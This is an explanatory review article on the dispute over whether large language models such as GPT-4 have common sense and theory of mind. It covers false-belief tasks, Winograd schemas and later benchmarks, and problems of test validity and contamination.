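# Do Large Language Models Understand People? The Dispute over Common Sense and Theory of Mind since GPT-4

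## What is in dispute and how it is tested

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Since early 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether the best of these models understand people, in the sense of working out what someone believes, wants or intends. Much of the argument is about how models respond to stories a few sentences long. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket, closes the basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and then leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, continued the words "John will look for the cat in the" with "basket". This is correct because John did not see Mark move the cat.

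Researchers disagree about how much a language model's correct answers to theory-of-mind tasks show. Early studies took them to show a good deal. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, and suggested that the ability to track other people's mental states may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. A Microsoft Research report credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind" (quoted in Hu, Sosa and Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025). Sceptics answered that the tests were few, that versions of them were probably in the training data, and that a program could pass them without understanding people. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes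 to Kosinski's stories, and GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, began to get them wrong.

### How a model answers, and how researchers read the answer

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text for each further token in the reply.

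In the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. This objective makes no reference to beliefs or people. Kosinski argues that it doesn't need to, because written language is full of characters who are mistaken, and keeping track of what characters believe would help a program predict how their stories continue. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and after that on the judgements of human raters, so that it produces replies people prefer. Reasoning models, a more recent type, are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they reply.

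The software sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the scores of two tokens differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the odds of the higher-scoring one against the other are e^(*d*/*T*) to 1. Suppose "basket" scores 2 points above "box" and these are the only two candidates. The model then produces "basket" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 98% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it should in principle always produce the top-scoring token, but Kosinski still saw slight variation in GPT-4's responses at that setting.

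One way to score a model is to ask it a question and grade the reply, but replies vary in wording and Kosinski had hundreds of thousands to grade, so the test used unfinished sentences whose next word shows the model's answer, like the one about John above. To measure how consistently the model gave an answer, Kosinski raised the temperature to 1 and collected 1,000 completions. GPT-4 wrote "basket" in 99.4% of them. With that many completions, the sampling error is at most about 3 percentage points either way.

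When a developer gives access to the model's probabilities, researchers can feed in the story and the unfinished sentence and read off the probabilities of "basket" and "box" without counting answers. For answers longer than a word, they usually add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer and take the candidate with the highest total. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) use this log-likelihood scoring in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*.

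Asking a model a question and measuring the probabilities it assigns to words can give different results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models. In one of its examples, a researcher can measure whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Direct measurement generally gave results as good as questioning or better, and Hu and Levy concluded that failing a question does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Their experiments tested grammar and plausible wording rather than reasoning about beliefs, but the same caution seems to apply. This is a particular problem for this dispute because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for its chat models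 at the time, including GPT-4. Researchers who wanted to compare GPT-4's probabilities for "basket" and "box" had to sample its output and count the answers.

### Common sense and theory of mind

In this field, common sense means the everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that nearly all adults share and rarely state. For example, adults know that cups break when they fall on stone, and that someone searching every pocket at the front door has probably lost a key.

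The second of those examples involves theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, calls it "our common-sense belief-desire psychology", and Ullman likewise counts it as a pillar of common-sense reasoning. Theory of mind and the rest of common sense are hard to test separately. For example, to infer that a person looking at a transparent bag knows what is in it, one has to know both that the contents are visible through the plastic and that people learn from what they see.

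The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with various problems, to find out whether the animal inferred what the actor wanted. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. According to Wellman, primatologists at first answered no to the question in the title and set it aside. Child psychologists took it up and asked at what age a child has a theory of mind.

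### The two classic false-belief tasks

A test of theory of mind needs a character who is wrong about something. If Maxi leaves chocolate in a cupboard and it stays there, a child can correctly say where Maxi will look by naming where the chocolate is, without considering what Maxi believes. If someone moves the chocolate without Maxi knowing, naming its location gives the wrong answer, because Maxi still believes it is in the cupboard.

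Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created the first standard version of the false-belief test in 1983. In their story, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Psychologists call this the unexpected-transfer task. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 for use with autistic children, and their version, in which Anne moves something that Sally has put away, became the standard one. The story about John's cat has the same structure, with different characters and objects.

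Children also answer two control questions about where the object was in the beginning and where it is now. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* describes a procedure in which a child gets credit for the belief question only if they also answer both control questions correctly. The controls help identify children who have lost track of the story, but they show less about how a child who has followed it arrives at the answer about Maxi.

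The unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987, uses a misleading container. A child sees a Smarties box, says that there are Smarties in it, opens it and finds something else. The experimenter closes the box and asks what another person, who has not looked inside, will think it contains. Some versions also ask what the child thought before opening it. *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers* used a chocolate box full of coloured pencils. As a control, the experimenter first asked what is usually in the box, since a child who has never seen the brand has no reason to expect chocolate. Kosinski's version for language models uses a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside, and the model must complete a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what the bag is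 full of.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies to find the age at which children pass. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Below about 41 months they did significantly worse than chance because, instead of guessing, they named the place where the chocolate really was. They reached 50% correct at about 44 months and did reliably better than chance from about four years. Each further year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, which takes a child from 50% at 44 months to roughly 75% a year later. The transfer and contents tasks were equally hard, and children did equally well whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a real person.

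These ages vary by country and by test design. *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind*, a study of Japanese children, reports that 13 of 27 five-year-olds and 19 of 27 six-year-olds passed a standard task. Nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis offered two possible answers, but Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) describes research in which children who chose among three boxes did not succeed reliably until the age of six or seven. "The level of a six-year-old" is therefore an imprecise measure of a child's ability and an even less precise measure of a program's.

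*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most work on theory of mind in machines relied on false-belief tests, usually Sally–Anne and Smarties.

### How a right answer can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The Sally–Anne story has been in print since 1985 and is retold in textbooks and on web pages, so a model trained on many copies might supply the answer "basket" from memory. Keller and Eisenmann report this objection against studies that gave GPT-4 published tests. Kosinski tried to avoid the problem by using new stories, which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote in August 2021, and models whose training data, by Kosinski's account, predated September 2021. New stories rule out word-for-word recall, but a model could still rely on a familiar plot,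 such as that of a cat that changes containers while its owner is out.

A shortcut is a surface pattern that yields the right answer without the ability being tested. The three-box experiments show people using one. With two boxes, a child can reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he will get it wrong and look in the only wrong box. With three boxes, this rule fails because there are two wrong boxes. A language model might likewise have learned the pattern that characters in such stories look where the object isn't.

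The usual check is a true-belief control, which changes the story only so that John stays and watches Mark move the cat. A program that treats every character as mistaken still answers "basket" and fails. A three-year-old who always names the real location would pass this control and fail the original, so neither story is much use alone.

The more general worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with the mirror test, in which a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would not make the test worthless for children, who have not been programmed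 to respond this way.

According to a dilemma that Kosinski posed and Ullman restates, researchers must either accept the standard tests and grant that models have a theory of mind, or deny that models have one and rethink the tests for humans too. Ullman rejects this choice because he thinks a test can be valid for one kind of test-taker and invalid for another.

A test is also less valid if a child or model can fail it despite having the ability it is meant to measure. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the Sally–Anne task is hard even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, because the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. Difficulty with any of these steps may lead a child or a model to a wrong answer.

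### Three questions under one name

People who ask whether a model "has" theory of mind may be asking whether it gives the right answer. GPT-4 often does on the standard stories, and Ullman also starts from the fact that GPT-3.5 passed the stories Kosinski first published.

People who ask whether a model understands a story may be asking whether its answers stay right when the story changes. Ullman gives the analogy of a machine that gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be above 99%, but the one failure is good evidence that it memorised a table and never learned to multiply. If the analogy holds for stories, failures on a few well-chosen alterations can outweigh a high score. Whether it holds is one of the main points of disagreement, since a person who can multiply also sometimes makes mistakes.

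Or they may be asking whether the model gets its answers by representing minds. That would mean something inside it represents John's belief separately from the cat's location, and its answer depends on that representation. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation, and they attribute much of the conflict in the literature to some studies testing the first and others the second. Test scores are only indirect evidence about the computation. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, one at a time and letting the evidence accumulate, as researchers who study animals and children do. This can take decades. Forty-six years after Premack and Woodruff asked their question about the chimpanzee,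 Wellman still described it as doubtful whether apes understand false beliefs.

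## Tests of common sense, from Winograd schemas to 2026

AI researchers found shortcuts in tests of common sense years before anyone gave a language model a false-belief story. Many thought common sense needed more than statistics about which words occur together, partly because people seldom write down what everybody knows, and partly because a single everyday fact has so many uses. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that an object that doesn't fit into a container won't fit into a smaller one either. This is true of a trophy in a suitcase and of milk in a bottle, and people can use it to follow a story, pack a bag or program a robot.

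### One word that changes the answer

The Winograd schema challenge was meant to test for such knowledge with pronouns. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2011 and published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

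Nothing else in the sentence has changed, so grammar and the order of the nouns cannot explain why readers change their answer. Kocijan and colleagues explain it by what readers know about permits. Officials might refuse a permit because they fear violence or because the demonstrators advocate it, but rarely because the demonstrators fear it. It seemed that a program would need some knowledge of this kind to pick the right group in both versions.

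Levesque added rules to exclude sentences that could be solved in easier ways. They rule out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also rule out one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The designers also meant to ask only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. People mostly score between 90% and 96% on tests of this type, though one study reported 86.5%.

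### How language models passed, and why few were convinced

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, and the best of six programs got 58% of 60 pronoun questions right. Language models beat that score within three years. They need no special machinery to take the test. A researcher replaces "it" in the sentence about the trophy with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and checks which version the model gives the higher probability. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the standard set of 273 sentences in 2019. By the end of that year, another group had reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of similar sentences. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without fine-tuning.

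Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. Some of the doubts came before machines did well on the challenge. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would attract clever techniques for this one type of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding.

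Other doubts came from the sentences themselves. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so word association is enough to find the answer. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273. That can't be the whole explanation, because a program that got those 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%.

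In 2021 Elazar and colleagues made a broader case, blaming high scores on lax scoring, leftover cues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Their experiments covered fine-tuned models, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't explain how GPT-3 reached 88.3%. Researchers also tested whether models that choose the right noun can recognise the right explanation for the choice, and in 2022 models still seemed unable to do so.

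Kocijan and colleagues argue that it was a mistake to assume a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People use what they know about trophies and suitcases to work out the pronoun, but a machine might do it another way. The sentences also tested a narrow range of common sense. Only one involved reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, so even a perfect score would have shown almost nothing about theory of mind.

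### The successors, and how filtering works

Between 2018 and 2019, several groups built larger tests that covered more of everyday life and had more protection against shortcuts. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) used a database of everyday concepts to find several that were related to a starting concept in the same way. They then paid online workers to write questions that only one of those concepts would answer. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) quotes a question that asks where on a river you can catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The options include a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. All three are associated with rivers, so association alone doesn't identify the waterfall as the answer. The finished test has 12,247 questions.

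*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 38,000 questions about social situations. In one, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the right answer for why is so that nobody else can hear. People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to use a recognisable style, which a model can learn to spot. The researchers therefore took many wrong answers from workers who were correctly answering a different question about the same kind of situation. In 2019, models scored more than 20 percentage points below people.

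Each question in *PIQA* (2019) gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, to test knowledge of what objects are like and how they can be used. Its creators expected someone would eventually match human scores by fine-tuning a model heavily on similar questions, and wrote that this was "not the point". They believed that knowledge of objects should come from interaction with the world.

Other tests used models to filter out easy items. To build *SWAG* (2018), a test in which a program chooses what happens next in a scene, researchers trained simple models to tell right endings from wrong ones by style alone, such as length and common words. They repeatedly changed the wrong endings and retrained the models until the models' accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) did the same with the strongest language models of the time and recommended that benchmarks, or standard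 tests, keep changing as models improve.

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes a different filter, used on WinoGrande, a 2019 set of about 44,000 Winograd-style sentences. WinoGrande's designers used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data to predict the answer from those numbers, threw out the sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated this on the rest. These classifiers can only add up weighted features, so if one predicts the answer correctly, the sentence probably contains a surface cue. For instance, "advanced rock climbing" is associated more with "strong" than with "weak". The filter left 12,282 sentences.

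This removes only the cues that these particular classifiers can find. It also often discards one sentence of a pair and keeps the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner, so their answers are no longer guaranteed to depend on a single word. Bad sentences can survive too, since a classifier will also fail on a sentence that makes no sense. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

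Models soon came close to human scores on WinoGrande. People score 94%, and the best model in the original paper scored 79.1%. A fine-tuned model called UNICORN passed 91% within about two years. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists results for later general-purpose models, including 80.2% for the largest Llama 2, 83.7% for Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given a few solved examples first.

### GPT-3 and social questions in 2022

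Researchers extended these tests to theory of mind shortly before they began testing GPT-4. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 1,954 questions from Social IQa, each with three possible answers, and counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Even after seeing up to 35 solved examples, GPT-3 scored at most 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, put the human score at more than 85%.

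GPT-3 often mixed up the people in a story. In one test question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's kids, and the model has to say what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want. The expected answer was that Tracey would want to let Aubrey know that she is appreciated. GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher when the question was about the main character.

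Sap and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with 1,861 questions about computer-generated stories of the Sally–Anne type. GPT-3 got 90–100% right on questions about where the moved object was or had been. It got at most 60% right on questions about where a character would look for the object, or where one character thought another would look, and guessing would give 50%. When given a few examples, it tended to name the object's latest location, much as the youngest children do.

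The researchers argued that making models bigger was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence. Some evidence against this appeared that same year, when Google's much larger PaLM reached 73% on Social IQa. A model fine-tuned on the test's own training questions had reached 83%. In March 2023, Microsoft's researchers used their own examples to present GPT-4 as a model with common sense. By 2026, the leading models scored close to humans on most of the tests from 2018 and 2019.

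### What a high score predicts

If these tests measure common sense, a model that does well on them should also do well on other tasks that call for it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether this holds for 23 models from six families. They scored every model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, on a cleaned-up or reworded version of each, and on eight further tasks. These included false-belief stories, sarcasm, indirect requests, and stories in which objects change their physical state. They then compared how each test ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

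The common-sense tests predicted results on the false-belief stories and the stories about physical changes fairly well, but predicted little else consistently. WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief stories, while scores on WinoWhat, which paraphrases the WinoGrande sentences, had a correlation of only 0.35. Rewording shouldn't matter much in a test of common sense, so part of the higher figure may come from how models handle one particular format. The scores were also a poor guide for choosing a model. On average, the top three models on a common-sense test and the top three on one of the other tasks had little more than one model in common at best.

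The correlations might only reflect general ability, with better models scoring higher on every test. To check, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for each model's size, family, and results on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. No correlation remained statistically significant, though 23 models are too few for much confidence in a null result after so many adjustments. A different analysis, which predicted each family's scores from those of the other five, gave the benchmarks more support. Size and general ability alone predicted accuracy on false-belief stories worse than assuming the average for every model. Adding the common-sense scores raised the explained share of the variation to 48%.

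The scores therefore seem to carry some information about common sense, but less than the tests' names suggest. Tests and tasks from the same domain generally correlated less than those from different domains, whereas Social IQa should predict social tasks best if it measures a distinct social ability. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and none was a leading commercial model, so the relationship could be different for those.

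### Trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake that models were known to make. In one, you must decide whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. In another, your internet connection is down, and you must decide whether to google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. Tang gave the questions to eight models without examples or instructions, and another model graded the answers.

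| Model | Correct replies | Questions answered correctly in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The results date from early 2026, and such scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models gained 31 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Models averaged 40% on the two hardest categories. One contains questions like the one about the rental car, in which an object has to come along. The other is about whether someone can see a thing from where they are. Every model got three of the questions wrong every time. In a similar test by the company Opper AI, most of the 53 models recommended walking to a nearby car wash.

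Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 replies per model imply only three. With three runs, each category score for a model rests on 15 replies, so a single reply moves it by 6.7 points. Tang finds that extended thinking, a reasoning mode, makes models worse at some kinds of question, but the largest drop, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics, amounts to four replies. The overall gain from extended thinking is also small, at about three points.

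Tang thinks that the models have the relevant common-sense knowledge but fail to use it. Walking is usually the sensible choice when a place is nearby, and a model that has seen this advice many times repeats it without considering what the errand is for. GPT-4o's results fit this account. It got none of the questions right in which an object must come along. Guessing between options such as walking and driving would have produced some correct answers, so something was biasing it towards the wrong option. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes a more general form of this weakness, in which models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed. The survey attributes this partly to training on next-word prediction, which rewards the usual continuation.

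Asking the same models whether a car has to be at the car wash to be washed would test this directly. If a model answers yes and still recommends walking, it has the knowledge but isn't using it. BrainBench has no such paired questions, so this part of Tang's explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers disagree in the same way about models that fail on altered false-belief stories.

Even if the explanation is right, it only partly excuses the models. We would forgive a friend who once set off on foot to return a rental car, but if he did such things regularly, most of us would say he had no common sense, however well he could explain what a rental agency is for. If common sense is only a stock of knowledge, the models may well have it. In everyday use, the term also includes applying that knowledge at the right moment, and on BrainBench the best model failed to do so in about one reply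 in five.

But BrainBench's questions come from known failures of language models, so they can't show how often models go wrong in ordinary use. Leelawat and Griffin tested models on material that was not chosen to trip them up. They adapted a detective board game in which players read about a case piece by piece and write answers in their own words, and they graded people and models on the same scale. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. Roughly half of the rise came when reasoning models arrived. Models did relatively worse on the longer cases. Reading a long document and answering freely is close to what Kocijan and colleagues had suggested in place of short multiple-choice questions, and a program with no grasp of everyday life could hardly do well at it.

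### Whether people find the questions easy, and agree on the answers

Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for any adult but did not test them on a group of people, and it is doubtful that every category is that easy. One category is about underestimating exponential growth, and another is about popular misconceptions in physics, which are mistakes that many people make. Models averaged 95% on the growth questions, and a human group might well have done worse. The rental-car question is probably easy for people, but it is unknown how many would get it wrong when answering quickly.

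Some of the older tests include items that sensible people could answer differently. Sap and colleagues give an example from Social IQa in which Tracy carries a baby for nine months and gives birth. The question is what will happen to Tracy, and the options include "cry" and "take care of her baby". A model can lose a point here even if it knows all it needs to about childbirth.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, think that this problem affects the whole approach. They point to audits in which annotators relabelled benchmark items and contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. Their alternative has no official answers. They used 4,407 short statements that 2,046 Americans had rated, with about 23 people rating each one. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they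 thought most other people would. The researchers then asked 35 models the same two questions.

A statement's consensus measures how far people agree about it. If a share *p* of the raters accept the statement, its consensus is 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Its awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority view, and its score is the square root of the product of consensus and awareness. Of 22 people, 19 agreed that experience is imperative to run a country (a consensus of 0.73) and 21 expected others to agree (an awareness of 0.95), so the statement scored 0.83. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" scored much lower, since only 12 of 21 people agreed with it.

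Nguyen and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves and scored the statements separately for each. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, but people still agreed far less than they would need to for a single answer key to be valid. The scores derived from the models' answers correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at best, and at 0.13 for GPT-4o. One reason is that many models give nearly all their probability to one answer, even where people are divided.

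The researchers also scored each model like a participant, by how often it sided with the majority and how often it predicted the majority correctly. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median participant. The best, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral AI, outscored 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model from Google, scored about the same as GPT-4.

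That last result suggests that the measure reflects agreement with majority opinion more than competence in everyday matters. Nguyen and colleagues intend something like this, because they regard common sense as whatever a community holds in common. But their statements include hundreds of aphorisms and lines from campaign emails. If common sense is what nearly all adults know, a saying that 57% of people accept isn't part of it, and a model that rejects the saying hasn't made a mistake. Almost all the models did better on statements about facts and the physical world. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust answer keys on social and evaluative questions, but much less reason to think that models are ignorant of what everybody knows. It provides little evidence about theory of mind, since hardly any of the statements require inferring what another person believes or wants.

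## The March 2023 report on GPT-4 and the objections to its method

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase "a very advanced theory of mind" comes from this report, but its main claim was that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes the evidence as the model's success on new tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law.

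As with common sense, the Microsoft researchers tested theory of mind with their own examples, asking GPT-4 about short stories modelled on the classic false-belief tests. These included modified Sally–Anne stories, according to Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) puts GPT-4's accuracy at 90% or more, on what it calls a few examples. Critics mostly objected to the method, arguing that answers obtained this way couldn't support such a strong verdict.

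### A few stories in one format

Ma and colleagues argue that a few examples in a single format can't show whether a model is reasoning about beliefs or using a shortcut. Bubeck and colleagues asked questions, while Kosinski used unfinished sentences, and either format might happen to suit the model. If GPT-4 answered correctly when asked where Juanita will look for her towel, but then marked the same answer false in a true-or-false quiz, its first answer would be weak evidence that it had worked out what Juanita believes.

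To test for this, Ma and colleagues wrote 30 versions each of the Sally–Anne and Smarties stories, with different names, places and objects. For each Sally–Anne story they asked where the object was, where it had been, where each of two characters would look for it, and where each would expect the other to look. They asked the questions in six formats, from multiple choice to open-ended text completion. GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models gave inconsistent answers across questions and formats.

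This inconsistency counts against a "very advanced" ability, though some of it may come from the question formats, since a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail a question. Bigger tests also introduce errors. In the sample story that Ma and colleagues print, Neila moves a towel from a closet to a cabinet while Juanita is out. The answer key has Neila looking in the closet and Juanita in the cabinet, which is backwards. This is probably a misprint, but if the scoring contained the same error, a model would lose points for correct answers.

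One clear success can show that a machine is able to do something, as long as luck and memory can't explain it, but measuring how well the machine does it takes more than a few examples. A model that gets such stories right only 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts, even if nobody chose the stories with the model's answers in mind.

Arkoudas (2023), one of GPT-4's harshest critics, defends small, hand-made tests in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. Arkoudas points out that nearly all large tests of reasoning use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, because a computer can mark them. A model can get these right for the wrong reasons. With a handful of problems, a researcher can read the model's explanations, question it about them and see where it goes wrong.

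### One model, and no comparison group

The Microsoft researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not released, so outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same model. Ma and colleagues add that GPT-4 is in effect a single subject. A psychologist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment with a new group of children, but researchers testing GPT-4 have no new group to test. OpenAI could also replace the public version at any time.

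Later researchers partly solved this by using dated versions and publishing their materials. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, tested the version of GPT-4 dated 14 March 2023 and released their prompts and scripts. A fixed version of a model is in one way easier to retest than a child, because a child may remember the first session. But researchers can retest a version only as long as the company keeps it available, and results from a released version can't confirm what an earlier one did.

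The report also had no comparison group of people. This matters less for the classic stories, which psychologists have used for decades, because adults are already known to usually pass the Sally–Anne test. But modified or newly invented stories may be harder for people too, so Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers measure human performance whenever they can instead of assuming it is perfect. On the hardest task that Gandhi and colleagues set, people gave the expected answer only 72% to 82% of the time. A model that scored 75% on it would be about average compared with those people, but would look poor if researchers assumed that adults always answer correctly.

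### Contamination

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't search it for the Sally–Anne story. Gandhi and colleagues advise caution about the Microsoft results because the story may have leaked into that data. François Chollet made a more general argument in 2019, that benchmarks measure skill and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. Krakauer lists this argument among the replies to the report, although it predates the report.

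OpenAI did check the tests in its own technical report on GPT-4 for contamination. According to Arkoudas, it took three random strings of 50 characters from each test item and looked for them in the training data. This method can find copies but not paraphrases. For example, "Maxi puts the chocolate in the cupboard and goes out to play" and "After leaving his chocolate in the cupboard, Maxi went outside" describe the same events, but the longest string they share, "chocolate in the cupboard", has only 25 characters. A model could have been trained on hundreds of retellings like the second sentence, and the check would still find no match for the first.

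The check can also miss a training document that contains only a part of a long item that the strings don't cover, since three 50-character strings cover at most 5% of a 3,000-character item. Arkoudas concludes that passing such a check doesn't guarantee that a model has not in effect seen the problem before.

Children hear many stories about characters who are mistaken, and we still credit them with understanding a new one, so a model's exposure to similar stories doesn't by itself discredit its answers. The important question is whether the model learned something that carries over to new cases or only which words usually come next in this kind of story. Access to the training data would at least let outsiders choose test stories that differ from it in known ways, but they couldn't read GPT-4's training data and had to guess how their stories differed.

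#### When a company can train on the test

A company can also train a model on test items after researchers have published them or sent them to the model. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They compare it to taking a program that has memorised a multiplication table and adding each product it missed, which raises its score but doesn't teach it to multiply.

This could undermine the usual exchange between sceptics and developers. If a sceptic publishes a false-belief story that GPT-4 gets wrong, and GPT-4 gets it right six months later, the model may have improved or OpenAI may have trained it on that story. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so, which makes training away only a possible explanation for the improvement. Hu and colleagues suggest testing openly available models, which researchers can download and freeze. This is sound advice for studying language models in general,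 but it can't settle a claim about GPT-4, whose inner workings only OpenAI can examine.

#### New items and designs that resist contamination

The simplest defence is to write new items, as Kosinski did and as Strachan and colleagues did later for some of their tests. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, point out that even this may not work with closed models, because developers may go on training a model after its stated cutoff date and outsiders can't tell when or on what. New items also take work to write, and they may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores hard to compare over time. Keeping the questions secret avoids some of these problems, but it prevents others from checking the results, and the tester still has to send the questions to the developer's computers.

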